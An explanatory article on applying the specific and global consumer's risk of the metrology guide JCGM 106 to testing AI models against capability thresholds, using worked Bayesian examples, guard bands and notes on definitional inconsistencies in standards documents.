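# Specific and global consumer's risk when an AI model is tested against a capability threshold

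## Testing an AI model against a limit

A capability threshold is a level of ability above which an AI developer or a regulator treats a model differently, for example by requiring stronger safeguards before release. The ability is usually a dangerous one, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Tests of whether a model is over the threshold have error, because the same model gets a somewhat different score on a different sample of tasks, or even on a second run of the same tasks. A model that is over the threshold will therefore sometimes score under it.

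Suppose a developer tests one new model against a threshold of 60 points. The model scores 59, so it passes. Before release, someone at the company or at a regulator has to say how likely the pass is to be wrong.

A model that scores 59 passes a test with a limit of 60, but its true capability may still be over 60. In metrology, the study of measurement, the specific consumer's risk is the probability that this model's true capability is over 60, given its score of 59. The global consumer's risk describes the rule that passed the model. It is the probability that a model is over 60 and passes anyway, and one can calculate it before testing anything. If the model had scored 52, the specific risk would be far smaller, but the global risk would be the same because it doesn't depend on any particular score.

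*Risk calculations for conformity assessment in practice* (Allard, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of plastic waste bags that must be at least 13.3 micrometres thick at a certain spot. A laboratory measures the bags with a typical error of 1 micrometre and passes any bag that measures 13.3 or more. A bag that measures 14 and a bag that measures 16 both pass, but if the laboratory knows nothing else about the bags, the first has a 24.2% chance of being too thin and the second a 0.3% chance.

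Those figures are for single bags. Allard and colleagues also calculate how often, across the factory's whole output, a bag is thick enough but fails the test. This happens to 6.7% of all bags when the average thickness is 15 micrometres, and to 2.5% after the factory raises the average to 17. The laboratory uses the same instrument and rule in both cases, so this kind of figure depends on what the factory makes as well as on how the laboratory tests it.

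### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms "specific consumer's risk" and "global consumer's risk", like most of the others needed here, come from JCGM 106, a guide that the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published in 2012. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reprinted it in full as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide covers conformity assessment (deciding whether an item meets a stated requirement) when the decision is based on a measurement. For the specific and global risks, the guide cites *A probabilistic approach to measurement based decisions* (Rossi and Crenna, 2006).

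Seven international organisations formed the committee in 1997 to maintain two reference works they had prepared in 1993, a guide to measurement uncertainty and a vocabulary of metrology. The director of one of them, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France, chairs the committee. The working group on uncertainty wrote JCGM 106, which the national bodies of ISO and IEC, two large standards organisations, adopted as part 4 of ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement*. The 2012 text has had no successor so far, and the committee's web page, BIPM's *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM)*, still lists it among the committee's publications.

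The committee's guide addresses two problems, which match the two answers above. A newer introduction to the whole series, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), links each problem to a risk. The first problem is to set a passing score that gives a desired probability of conformity for a single measured item, which concerns the specific risk. The second is to set a passing score that gives acceptable confidence on average over a number of "nominally identical" items, which concerns the global risk.

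The committee had in mind items like gauge blocks, grocery scales and blood samples, but the definitions aren't restricted to physical objects, and in the 2023 introduction the committee allows for measuring a property of a "virtual object". The working group has begun to look at AI. It held a workshop in November 2025, and according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), its members came away wanting a terminology that both metrologists and AI researchers recognise. From the AI side, *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes current evaluation research as "a sort of wild-west of largely incommensurable practices" that makes little use of metrology. Neither field has a settled way of applying these terms to AI models, so the translation below is one reasonable choice.

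### A running example

One set of numbers will serve for all the calculations. They are fictional, picked for easy arithmetic, and describe no real test or model.

- The scale measures a dangerous capability, and the highest permissible true capability is 60.
- The true capabilities of comparable models follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5.
- The error of the test follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.
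- A model passes if it scores 60 or less.
- The new model scores 59.

A normal distribution is a bell curve, and its standard deviation measures its width. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Most of the comparable models therefore have a true capability between 45 and 55, and about 2.3%, or one in 44, are over 60.

Unlike a student in a school exam, a model passes this test by scoring low. Similarly, in one of the committee's examples, a sample of industrial waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre.

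The table translates the main terms of JCGM 106.

| Term in JCGM 106 | For an AI model | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand: the quantity that one intends to measure | True capability: what the model can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools and effort | Unknown |
| Measured value | The test score | 59 |
| Tolerance limit: a bound on permissible true values | The highest true capability that still conforms; in AI policy, the threshold | 60 |
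| Acceptance limit: a bound on permissible measured values | The highest score at which a model passes | 60 |
| Guard band: the interval between the two limits | A safety margin, in points of score | None |
| Decision rule: a documented rule for how measurement uncertainty enters the decision to accept or reject | The written rule that turns a score into a pass or a fail | Pass at 60 or below |
| Conformance probability: the probability that an item meets the requirement | The probability that the model's true capability is at or below the tolerance limit | Depends on the score and on what one knew before the test |

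The tolerance limit and the acceptance limit are both 60 here, so they are easy to confuse. The tolerance limit applies to the model's true capability, which nobody can observe. An inspector likewise cannot directly observe the length of a steel gauge block and infers it from a micrometer reading. The acceptance limit applies to the reading, which for an AI model is the score.

When the acceptance limit equals the tolerance limit, metrologists call this simple acceptance. A cautious tester can instead set the acceptance limit below the tolerance limit. In the example, an acceptance limit of 57 would create a guard band of 3 points, and the model that scored 59 would fail. Fewer models over the tolerance limit would pass, but more models under it would fail. Moving the acceptance limit always reduces one of these errors and increases the other, whereas a more precise test can reduce both.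 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues for better metrology partly because it is expected to reduce the need for large safety margins.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. In the committee's example, a police radar has a typical error of 2% of the speed it measures, and the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h. They therefore need a reading of about 107 km/h. A regulator who failed an AI model only at scores above 63 would be giving developers the same benefit of the doubt.

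JCGM 106 gives no advice on where to set the tolerance limit. It regards the choice of the tolerance and acceptance limits as a business or policy decision and treats the tolerance limit as a fixed number in every calculation. People may well doubt whether 60 is the right limit, since the harm that a model of a given capability would do is hard to predict. That doubt is separate from measurement uncertainty, and improving the test will not settle it.

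### Who bears each error

A pass-or-fail test can be wrong in two ways. It can pass a model whose true capability is over the tolerance limit (a false pass) or fail a model that conforms (a false fail). The committee calls these errors false acceptance and false rejection. It also gives "false positive" as a synonym for false acceptance, which can confuse readers from AI safety, because someone who thinks of the test as an alarm for dangerous capability would call the same error a false negative.

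The probability of a false pass is called the consumer's risk because the cost usually falls on a consumer who buys a faulty item believing it is sound. The probability of a false fail is called the producer's risk because the cost usually falls on a producer who cannot sell a sound item. Each risk has a specific and a global form. In the notation of *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024), the specific risks are probabilities conditional on the measured value, and the global risks are unconditional. Writers on quality control who use "consumer's risk" without an adjective generally mean the global risk.

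For a dangerous capability, the consumer is the public. If a model over the limit is released with safeguards meant for a weaker one, it may harm people who have never used it. The producer is the developer, who holds back the model after a false fail or spends time and money on safeguards it did not need.

The parallel with trade is imperfect in one respect, because the public has no agreement with an AI developer. In trade, as JCGM notes, the producer and the consumer often agree on the acceptance limits. Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk" because both sides accept, at least implicitly, that they will share the consequences of wrong decisions. For an AI model, at best a regulator negotiates on the public's behalf. If the developer writes the decision rule alone, then the developer, as the producer, decides how much consumer's risk the public carries.

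### Before and after the test

The probability that a pass is wrong depends on the score, how far the score could differ from the model's true capability, and what levels of capability were plausible before the test.

The prior is a probability distribution for the model's true capability before the test result is known. In manufacturing, it usually comes from measurements of earlier items from the same production line. In the running example, it is the bell curve of comparable models, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so the new model had about a 2.3% chance of being over the limit before the test. This assumes that "comparable models" is a well-defined group and that the new model belongs to it, which is open to dispute for a frontier model.

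Standard uncertainty, the usual way to state how much doubt there is about a quantity, is the standard deviation of the distribution that expresses one's knowledge of that quantity. For the test alone it is 3 points, so a model with a true capability of 62 would score 60 or less, and pass, about one time in four. With a real test, evaluators have to estimate the standard uncertainty from the results. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show one way to do this in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They fit explicit statistical models to benchmark results, which lets them divide the variation in scores among its sources and estimate how difficult each test item is.

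The posterior is the distribution for the true capability once the score is known. Bayes' theorem gives it. For each possible true capability, one multiplies its prior probability by the probability that a model of that capability would get the observed score, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When the prior and the test error are both normal, the posterior is normal too, and its mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the score. The weight of each is one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

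- weight of the prior: 1/5² = 0.040
- weight of the score: 1/3² = 0.111
- posterior mean: (0.040 × 50 + 0.111 × 59) / (0.040 + 0.111) ≈ 56.6
- posterior standard deviation: 1/√(0.040 + 0.111) ≈ 2.6

The best estimate of the new model's true capability is 56.6, even though it scored 59. Models with a true capability a few points below 59 are much more common than models a few points above it, so a score of 59 more often comes from a weaker model that scored above its true capability than from a stronger one that scored below its own. The standard uncertainty of the estimate is 2.6, lower than the prior's 5 and the test's 3, because the posterior combines information from both.

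A tester with almost no prior knowledge would leave out the first term and use the score itself as the estimate, 59 with a standard uncertainty of 3. Much routine laboratory work does the same, as did Allard and colleagues for their single-bag figures. When a score is just under the limit, using 59 instead of 56.6 changes the risk considerably.

### When the method applies

JCGM 106 applies only if the item has a single scalar quantity of interest, meaning one number, defined in enough detail to have an essentially unique true value. The tester must also have corrected for every known systematic effect, meaning any error that pushes results in the same direction each time. The document covers only pass-or-fail decisions and leaves out rules that allow a retest.

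A capability score meets the first condition by convention, because someone chose to combine many skills into one number. It meets the second only if the tester fixes the prompts, tools and effort in advance, because inconsistent implementation and parameter choices can make scores unreliable (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a test that fails to draw out what a model can do will understate its capability on every run. The running example assumes that the test has no such bias.

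## The risk that one passed model is over the limit

JCGM 106, in OIML's reprint, defines the specific consumer's risk as the "probability that a particular accepted item is non-conforming". One calculates it from the conformance probability, which for the new model is the probability that its true capability is at or below 60, given its score of 59:

specific consumer's risk = 1 − conformance probability

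The formula applies only to passing scores. If the model had scored 61, it would have failed, so the only possible error would be a false fail. The probability of that error is the specific producer's risk, which equals the conformance probability.

Some writers use "consumer's risk" for a different probability. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) compare JCGM 106 with ISO 3534-2, a standard vocabulary of applied statistics. In ISO 3534-2, consumer's risk is the probability that an item passes, given a particular true value over the limit. In the example, a model with a true capability of 62 has a 25% chance of passing the test. Göb and colleagues consider such probabilities useful for designing an inspection but useless for interpreting a result, because the inspector doesn't know the true value. Someone with a score of 59 can't use the 25%, because the model's true capability could be 62, 56 or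 something else. They need the probability that the model is over the limit, given its score.

### The calculation for a score of 59

Bayes' theorem gives the new model a posterior mean of 56.6, which is a weighted average of the prior mean and the score.

Write t for a possible true capability, w₀ = 1/5² for the weight of the prior and wₘ = 1/3² for the weight of the score. The prior density at t, times the density of a score of 59 for a model of that capability, is proportional to

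exp(−½ [w₀(t − 50)² + wₘ(t − 59)²])

The expression in square brackets is a quadratic in t. Completing the square turns it into

(w₀ + wₘ)(t − y)² + constant, with y = (w₀ × 50 + wₘ × 59) / (w₀ + wₘ)

The constant doesn't depend on t, so it drops out when one rescales the posterior to add up to one. What is left is a normal distribution with mean y and weight w₀ + wₘ. Its standard deviation, the standard uncertainty of the estimate, is

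u = 1/√(w₀ + wₘ) = (5 × 3)/√(5² + 3²) ≈ 2.57

This uncertainty is the same for every model that takes the test, since the score doesn't appear in the formula. The score affects only the mean. It has about 74% of the total weight, so each additional point raises the mean by about 0.74 points.

To get the risk, one counts how many standard uncertainties lie between the estimate and the limit:

(60 − 56.62) / 2.57 ≈ 1.31

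About 90.6% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.31 standard deviations above its mean, so the conformance probability is 90.6% and the specific consumer's risk is 9.4%.

A spreadsheet is enough to calculate the conformance probability. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide for laboratories from the United Kingdom's accreditation service, UKAS, gives a formula for it. With the example's numbers, the formula is NORM.DIST(60, 56.62, 2.57, TRUE).

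JCGM 106 gives a very similar example, a Zener diode (an electronic component) whose breakdown voltage must be no higher than −5.40 volts. A measurement gives a best estimate of −5.47 volts with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 volts. The estimate is 1.4 standard uncertainties below the limit, so the diode has a 92% chance of conforming, and a buyer who accepts it runs a specific risk of 8%.

### Different passes carry different risks

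The same calculation for other passing scores gives very different answers. The last column shows the result for a tester who ignores the prior.

| Score | Best estimate of true capability | Specific risk | Specific risk if one ignores the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| 54 | 52.9 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 55 | 53.7 | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| 57 | 55.1 | 3.0% | 16% |
| 59 | 56.6 | 9.4% | 37% |
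| 60 | 57.4 | 15% | 50% |

All six models pass under the same rule, but the chance that a pass is wrong is about one in 20,000 at a score of 50 and about one in seven at a score of 60. Reporting only that a model passed therefore leaves out most of the information about its specific risk.

The risk also rises faster near 60. It goes up by about 0.3 percentage points between 50 and 54, and by almost 6 between 59 and 60. A developer who reports only "under 60" therefore leaves out more about the risk when the model is at 59 than when it is at 52.

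UKAS shows the same pattern for a material whose surface roughness must be between 1.5 and 1.9, measured with a standard uncertainty of 0.05. Under simple acceptance, a sample that measures 1.7 passes with a 0.01% risk. The risk is 2.3% at 1.8, 16% at 1.85, and 50% at the limit of 1.9. These figures use no prior, so the risk at the limit is 50% rather than something like the 15% in the example.

Because of the prior, a model can also fail the test and still probably be within the limit. A model that scores 61 fails, but its posterior mean is 58.1 and it has a 77% chance of conforming. A model is more likely than not to be over the limit only if it scores above about 63.6. If one trusts the prior, a fail under simple acceptance is therefore weaker evidence that a model is over the limit than it sounds.

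### Leaving out the prior

Many laboratories leave out the prior as a shortcut. For the new model, this gives an estimate of 59 with a standard uncertainty of 3. The limit is then (60 − 59)/3 ≈ 0.33 standard uncertainties above the estimate, and the specific risk is 37%, about four times the figure with the prior.

Ignoring the prior is the same as assuming a flat one, in which every level of capability was equally plausible before the test. Under this shortcut, true capabilities of 56 and 62 are equally likely after a score of 59, although 56 is almost nine times as common as 62 among comparable models.

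JCGM 106 allows the shortcut of using the score as it stands when prior knowledge is "meagre" compared with what the measurement supplies. In the formula, this means the test's standard uncertainty must be much smaller than the prior's, so that the score gets nearly all the weight. JCGM 106 treats this as typical of measurements that follow its parent document, the general guide to measurement uncertainty. A laboratory with an accurate instrument and little prior knowledge of the quantity it is measuring loses almost nothing by taking the shortcut.

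The example doesn't meet that condition. The test's standard uncertainty is 3 and the prior's is 5, so the prior has 26% of the weight. If the test's standard uncertainty were 0.5 instead, the prior would have about 1% of the weight, and a score of 59 would carry a risk of 1.4% with the prior and 2.3% without it. These differ by less than one percentage point, but the second is more than one and a half times the first. Risks this small depend on the outer tail of the distribution, where a slight shift in the mean causes a large proportional change.

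The opposite extreme is calibrating an instrument. A laboratory measures a reference object whose value it already knows very well, so the prior has nearly all the weight and the reading hardly changes the laboratory's estimate of that value. Instead, the laboratory learns about the instrument. Similarly, an AI evaluator who ran a new test on a thoroughly studied old model would learn mainly about the test.

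The shortcut overstates the risk in the table because most comparable models are well under the limit. It would understate the risk if the comparable models averaged 62 instead of 50, with the same spread. A score of 59 would then carry a risk of 47%, but the shortcut would still give 37%. So defending the shortcut as the safe choice requires an assumption about the prior, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

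### Guard bands

A risk of 37%, or even 9%, may be too high for a dangerous capability. A tester can limit the specific risk of every pass by setting a guard band below the tolerance limit, a method JCGM 106 calls guarded acceptance. The band is commonly twice as wide as the standard uncertainty of the test.

In the example this is 6 points, so a model passes only if it scores 54 or less, and the model that scored 59 fails. A score of exactly 54 is two standard uncertainties below the limit of 60. About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above its mean, so the specific risk at that score is about 2.3% if one ignores the prior. Lower scores carry less risk, so this is the maximum for any model that passes.

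The risk is about 2.3%, because only values above 60 count. The interval from 48 to 60, which is 54 plus or minus two standard uncertainties, leaves out about 4.5% of the probability, but half of that lies below 48, where the model is well within the limit. Readers who are used to 95% intervals may therefore expect a risk of 5%, which would count both tails.

When a tester publishes a 95% interval but not the full distribution, the interval can still be useful. If it lies entirely below the limit, the conformance probability is at least 95%, whatever the distribution's shape. If it extends above the limit, as the interval from 53 to 65 does for the model that scored 59, the reader needs to know the shape to tell how likely the model is to conform.

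#### The default in ISO 14253-1

JCGM 106 presents the band of two standard uncertainties as the default rule of ISO 14253-1, a standard for inspecting manufactured parts and measuring equipment. This was correct in 2012, but the third edition, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), changed the default to a conformance probability of at least 95%. ISO has since confirmed that edition.

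The reason for the change involves parts with both a lower and an upper limit, such as a shaft that can be too thin or too thick. If the limits are far apart, a part that measures at the edge of the acceptance interval can realistically violate only the nearer one, and its risk under the old rule was about 2.3%. If the limits are close together, the part might violate either, and its risk was nearly 5%. The annex to the standard, which India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), gives unnecessary production cost as the objection to a fixed band. The new default keeps the maximum risk at 5% in both cases.

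For a capability threshold, which has only an upper limit, the change raises the maximum risk from 2.3% to 5% and shrinks the guard band from 2 standard uncertainties to 1.65. When the change was still a proposal, Shakarji and Phillips (2015) calculated in *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules* that the new band would usually be 82.5% as wide as the old one. In the example, the new band is about 5 points wide, so a model passes if it scores 55 or less.

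The 95% is a default, and the parties can agree in writing on another figure. The tolerable risk varies with the stakes. Among UKAS's examples, the police accept a 0.1% risk of prosecuting a driver who was not speeding, while a gold miner sorting ore for further grading accepts a risk of up to 99.5% that a sample is not gold.

#### Who has to allow for the uncertainty

ISO 14253-1 also determines which side of the limit the guard band goes on. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, measurement uncertainty always counts against the party trying to prove something. A supplier must therefore measure a part inside the limit by the width of the band to show that it conforms, and a customer must measure it outside the limit by the same width to show that it doesn't.

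In the example, a developer would need a score of about 55 or less to prove that a model is under the limit, and a regulator would need a score of about 65 or more to prove that it is over. The score of 59 proves neither because it falls between these values, in the standard's "uncertainty zone".

This gives the party providing the proof a reason to improve its test. Suppose a developer used a test with a standard uncertainty of 10 points instead of 3. Under simple acceptance, a model that scored 55 would still pass, although its specific risk, ignoring the prior, would rise from 4.8% to 31%. Under the ISO rule, the guard band would widen to 16.5 points, and the model would have to score 43.5 or less to pass. UKAS deals with the same problem by not treating simple acceptance as a complete decision rule and requiring laboratories to add a condition, such as a maximum uncertainty for the test.

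#### When the cap fails

The caps of 2.3% and 5% depend on assumptions that a tester can easily get wrong.

- They ignore the prior, and ISO 14253-1 does so deliberately. A supplier and a customer can therefore use the rule without agreeing on what they knew beforehand. With the example's prior, the risk at a score of 54 is only 0.3%, so the band of 6 points is wider than a 2.3% cap requires. If comparable models averaged 62, the risk at 54 would be 6.6%, and the band would be too narrow.
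- They treat the standard uncertainty as known. If a tester estimates it from a handful of repeated runs, the estimate may itself be well off, and a distribution with heavier tails, the t-distribution, has to replace the normal one. With four runs, the risk at a distance of two standard uncertainties is about 7% instead of 2.3%.

A developer can do more runs by spending time and money, but the prior is harder to settle, and for a frontier model people may disagree about it indefinitely.

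### What a risk of 9% means

The new model's true capability is fixed, and is either over the limit or not. The 9% is how strongly someone would believe it is over the limit after seeing a score of 59, if they accept the example's prior and the test's stated error. This follows JCGM 106, where a probability distribution expresses belief in the possible values of a quantity, given a particular state of knowledge.

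Two competent people can therefore report different risks for the same model and the same score without either making an arithmetic mistake. One uses the prior and gets 9%, while the other ignores it and gets 37%. A report that gives only "9%" is incomplete because the reader needs to know which prior produced that figure.

In principle, one could still check such a number against frequencies. If one drew a very large number of models from the example's bell curve, tested them all and kept only those that scored 59, about 9% of those would have a true capability over 60. Nobody can do this for real frontier models, because there are too few of them and their true capabilities are unobservable.

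New information changes the risk even though the model stays the same, and the risk can rise even as the estimate becomes more precise. Suppose the developer runs the test a second time, with an independent error, and the model scores 59 again. The standard uncertainty of the estimate falls from 2.57 to 1.95, but the risk rises from 9.4% to about 11%. After one run, it was quite plausible that error had raised the score above the model's true capability. A second 59 makes that less plausible and moves the estimate up from 56.6 to 57.6. If the second score had been 55, the risk would have fallen to about 2%.

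The specific risk also leaves out how far over the limit the model might be. JCGM 106 sorts items into conforming and non-conforming, so a true capability of 60.1 counts the same as one of 70. The posterior shows the difference. For the model that scored 59, it gives a 9.4% probability of a true capability over 60, but only 1.8% for over 62 and 0.06% for over 65. If harm grows gradually with capability, most of that 9.4% is the chance of a model barely worse than a conforming one, with a true capability between 60 and 62. But the full 9.4% is the relevant figure if some new kind of attack becomes possible at 60.

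## The long-run rate of false passes

The 9.4% applies to one model with one score. A regulator still writing the rule "pass at 60 or below" has no scores yet and wants to know how often the rule will pass a model that is over the limit. This is the global consumer's risk, which JCGM 106, in OIML's reprint, describes as the probability that an item picked at random from a production process "will be falsely accepted following a measurement".

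A false pass occurs when a model's true capability is over 60 but it scores 60 or less. To find the global consumer's risk, JCGM 106 multiplies the probability that a model is over the limit by the probability that such a model passes. In the running example, 2.3% of models are over the limit and about 30% of those pass, so the risk is about 0.7%. The 2.3% comes directly from the prior, but the 30% is harder to calculate.

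### The formula

The general formula in JCGM 106 is a double integral. For the example, which has only an upper limit, it becomes

global consumer's risk = ∫₆₀^∞ ∫₋∞^60 g₀(t) h(s | t) ds dt

- g₀(t) is the prior density at a true capability t. It expresses how common models of that capability are.
- h(s | t) is the density of a score s for a model whose true capability is t. It describes the test.
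- The inner integral covers all the passing scores, from −∞ to the acceptance limit.
- The outer integral covers all the true capabilities over the tolerance limit.

The two limits are both 60 here, but they enter the formula in different places. Adding a guard band would lower the upper end of the inner integral without changing the range of the outer one.

The inner integral of h is the chance that a model of capability t passes. Since the test error is normal with a standard deviation of 3, this chance is Φ((60 − t)/3), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. That leaves a single integral:

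global consumer's risk = ∫₆₀^∞ g₀(t) Φ((60 − t)/3) dt

The long-run rate of false passes has no closed form, so it has to be computed numerically. Dividing the models over the limit into three groups shows where the risk comes from.

| True capability | Share of all models | Chance of passing | Over the limit and passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 62 | 1.455% | 39% | 0.567% |
| 62 to 65 | 0.685% | 16% | 0.108% |
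| Over 65 | 0.135% | 2% | 0.003% |
| All over 60 | 2.275% | 30% | 0.678% |

More than four-fifths of the risk comes from models that exceed the limit by two points or less. These are the most common nonconforming models and the hardest to tell apart from conforming ones.

### Counting resistors

JCGM 106 applies the formula to a supplier of precision resistors. Each resistor must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms. The supplier's machine produces resistors that average 1,500 ohms with a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10% of them don't conform. The supplier considers that too many to ship but doesn't want to pay for a better machine, so it measures every resistor with an ohmmeter that has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms. It accepts those that measure within 0.18 ohms of 1,500, which leaves a guard band of 0.02 ohms at each end.

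Out of 100 resistors, on average:

- 90 conform, of which the supplier accepts 83 and rejects 7
- 10 do not conform, of which the supplier rejects 9 and accepts 1

The global consumer's risk is 1%, because 1 resistor in 100 is bad and gets accepted. The global producer's risk is 7%. The supplier ships 84 resistors and throws away 16, and 7 of those 16, or 44%, were good. JCGM 106 describes discarding good resistors as the trade-off for making bad ones rarer among those shipped.

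### The same count for AI models

For the running example, a count of 100 is too small to show the false passes, so the table uses 10,000 models.

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforms | 9,500 | 272 | 9,772 |
| Over the limit | 68 | 160 | 228 |
| Total | 9,568 | 432 | 10,000 |

The global consumer's risk is 68 in 10,000, or 0.68%. The global producer's risk is 272 in 10,000, or 2.7%.

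The test fails 432 models although only 228 are over the limit. A regulator who took the share of failures as the share of dangerous models would put it at 4.3% instead of 2.3%. Göb and colleagues give a formula that connects these numbers:

global consumer's risk = share that passes − share that conforms + global producer's risk

In the example, this is 95.7% − 97.7% + 2.7% ≈ 0.7%. The share that passes equals the share that conforms only if false passes and false fails are equally common.

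The older way to find a global risk was to make such a count in a factory, by inspecting a large sample, measuring the accepted items again with a much more accurate instrument, and counting the bad ones. JCGM 106 uses probability distributions instead, so that one need not imagine a collection of measured items "that may not, in fact, exist". The calculated probabilities agree, on average, with measured frequencies only if the prior and the error distribution are right, although JCGM 106 says they always will. A factory can check both with the more accurate instrument, but AI evaluators have no such instrument for true capability.

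### Moving the limit or improving the test

The main practical use of the global risks is to calculate the effect of a rule before adopting it. Suppose the regulator lowers the acceptance limit from 60 to 57. Per 10,000 models, false passes fall from 68 to about 17, and false fails rise from 272 to about 939. The guard band prevents 51 false passes but adds 667 false fails, so it holds back about 13 conforming models for each model over the limit that it catches. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a false pass is compared with a false fail.

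Reducing the test's uncertainty lowers both risks, but not equally. If the standard uncertainty were 1 point instead of 3, with the acceptance limit back at 60, the global producer's risk would fall from 2.7% to 0.6%, while the global consumer's risk would only halve, from 0.68% to 0.34%. In a similar example in JCGM 106, using an instrument with a fifth of the uncertainty reduces the producer's risk from 1.5% to 0.07%, but the consumer's risk only from 0.1% to 0.04%.

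The difference comes from how the models are distributed. An imprecise test can measure models in the crowded region well below the limit as over it, causing many false fails. False passes can never exceed 2.3% of models, because only that share is over the limit. A precise test misclassifies only models close to the limit, where there are about as many on one side as on the other, so the two risks are similar.

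### Three quantities that share a name

The question "how often does this test pass a model that it shouldn't?" could mean any of three quantities. Each is the 68 false passes divided by a different total.

| Quantity | Running example | Resistors |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit and passed, out of all models | 68 / 10,000 = 0.68% | 1 / 100 = 1% |
| Over the limit, out of those that passed | 68 / 9,568 = 0.71% | 1 / 84 = 1.2% |
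| Passed, out of those over the limit (the miss rate) | 68 / 228 = 30% | 1 / 10 = 10% |

The formula in JCGM 106 gives the share of all tested models that are over the limit and pass. The share of passed models that are over the limit matters more to people affected by the models that passed, and the miss rate, which is the share of over-limit models that pass, matters to people who want to know whether the test can catch a dangerous model. A developer could truthfully describe the same test by saying that less than 1% of passed models are over the limit, or that the test misses almost a third of the models that are over the limit.

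The first two quantities are close here because nearly every model passes. The second equals the first divided by the share of models that pass, so if only one model in ten passed, the second would be ten times the first.

The three rates can also move in different directions. Suppose the comparable models averaged 62 instead of 50, with the same spread and the same test. About 66% of them would then be over the limit and 37% would pass. The share of all models that are over the limit and pass would rise to about 9%, and the share of passing models that are over the limit would rise to about 25%. The miss rate would fall from 30% to 14%, because a larger share of the models over the limit would be far over it, and those are easy to catch. The miss rate depends on how far over the limit those models are, whereas the other two rates also depend on how many models are over it.

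A 2010 NASA handbook on the risks of wrong decisions in calibration and testing avoids confusion between the first two by calling the first the "unconditional false accept risk" and the second the "conditional false accept risk". The second is one minus the share of accepted items that conform. For the AI models, it is 1 − 9,500/9,568, or about 0.7%.

### What the definitions say

The glossary definition of global consumer's risk in JCGM 106 doesn't match the document's formula. Clause 3.3.15 defines it as the "probability that a non-conforming item will be accepted" on the basis of a future measurement. Read on its own, this means the probability that an item passes given that it doesn't conform, which is the miss rate. A reader who went by this clause would answer 30% for the running example.

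The rest of the document shows that the committee meant the first quantity. Its explanation starts from an item chosen at random from the whole process, the formula multiplies by the prior density, and the passage on measured samples divides the number of non-conforming accepted items by the size of the whole sample. The definition of global producer's risk, in clause 3.3.16, has the same fault. It reads like the share of conforming items that fail, but the formula gives the share of all items that both conform and fail.

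Anyone trained on ISO 3534-2 naturally reads "global consumer's risk" as a miss rate, because that standard defines consumer's risk as the chance of passing at one particular true value over the limit. The miss rate is the average of these chances over all models that are over the limit. Göb and colleagues note that ISO 3534-2 has no global risk, so its readers have nothing there to compare "global consumer's risk" with.

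The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) was the worldwide association of the bodies that accredit laboratories. Its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) takes JCGM 106 as its primary reference but defines global risk in yet another way, as the average probability that an item that passed is bad or that an item that failed is good. The average over items that passed is the second quantity.

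Later in the guidelines, however, ILAC tells laboratories to calculate global risk with expressions 17 and 19 of JCGM 106, which give the first. Both expressions cover only consumer's risk, although ILAC's sentence also covers false rejections. Expressions 18 and 20 give the producer's risk.

The choice between the first two quantities often makes little difference in calibration, where most instruments pass. If 80% pass, capping the first quantity at 2% would let the second reach 2.5%. The gap would be much wider for a test that most models fail.

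One of ILAC's examples contains a more serious mix-up. In it, an item fails if the "global false accept risk for one or more measured values" exceeds 2%. By ILAC's own definition, a single measured value has a specific risk but no global risk.

The wording may change soon. According to the minutes of JCGM's January 2026 meeting, ILAC was reviewing the guidelines, planned to publish a revision by the end of the year, and asked the working group behind JCGM 106 to help align the two documents. A new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over ILAC's role on 1 January, according to BIPM's page *Global ACI*.

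### A slip in the ball-bearing example

Even the committee that wrote the formula once divided by the wrong total. In another of its examples, a manufacturer's ball bearings must have less than 2 micrometres of unwanted sideways motion. The motion averages 1 micrometre, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Motion can't be negative, so the prior is a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long right tail. This prior puts 4.2% of the bearings over the limit.

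The manufacturer measures each bearing with a standard uncertainty of 0.25 micrometres and wants a global consumer's risk of at most 0.1%. The committee plots the risk for a range of guard bands and finds from the graph that an acceptance limit of about 1.7 micrometres achieves this. The global producer's risk is then about 7.5%.

In OIML's reprint, the committee explains this 7.5% as a share of the bearings "that fail inspection": about 75 in every 1,000 of those would be good. But the formula gives a share of all the bearings inspected, so it should be 75 of every 1,000 that the manufacturer inspects. The guide's own figures show how much difference this makes. Out of 1,000 bearings:

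- 42 are over the limit, of which 1 passes and 41 fail
- 958 conform, of which 75 fail and 883 pass

The manufacturer therefore rejects 116 bearings, of which 75 (about 65%) conform. A manager who relied on the sentence in the guide would expect only 7.5% of the rejected bearings to conform, and might decide they weren't worth rechecking.

The slip is only in the explanation and doesn't affect the calculation of the acceptance limit. The example also describes its target loosely, as the fraction of non-conforming bearings that the manufacturer sells as conforming. Taken literally, that is the miss rate, which is 1 in 42, or 2.4%. If the manufacturer wanted a miss rate of 0.1%, the acceptance limit would have to be considerably lower than 1.7.

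### Release rules for AI workflows

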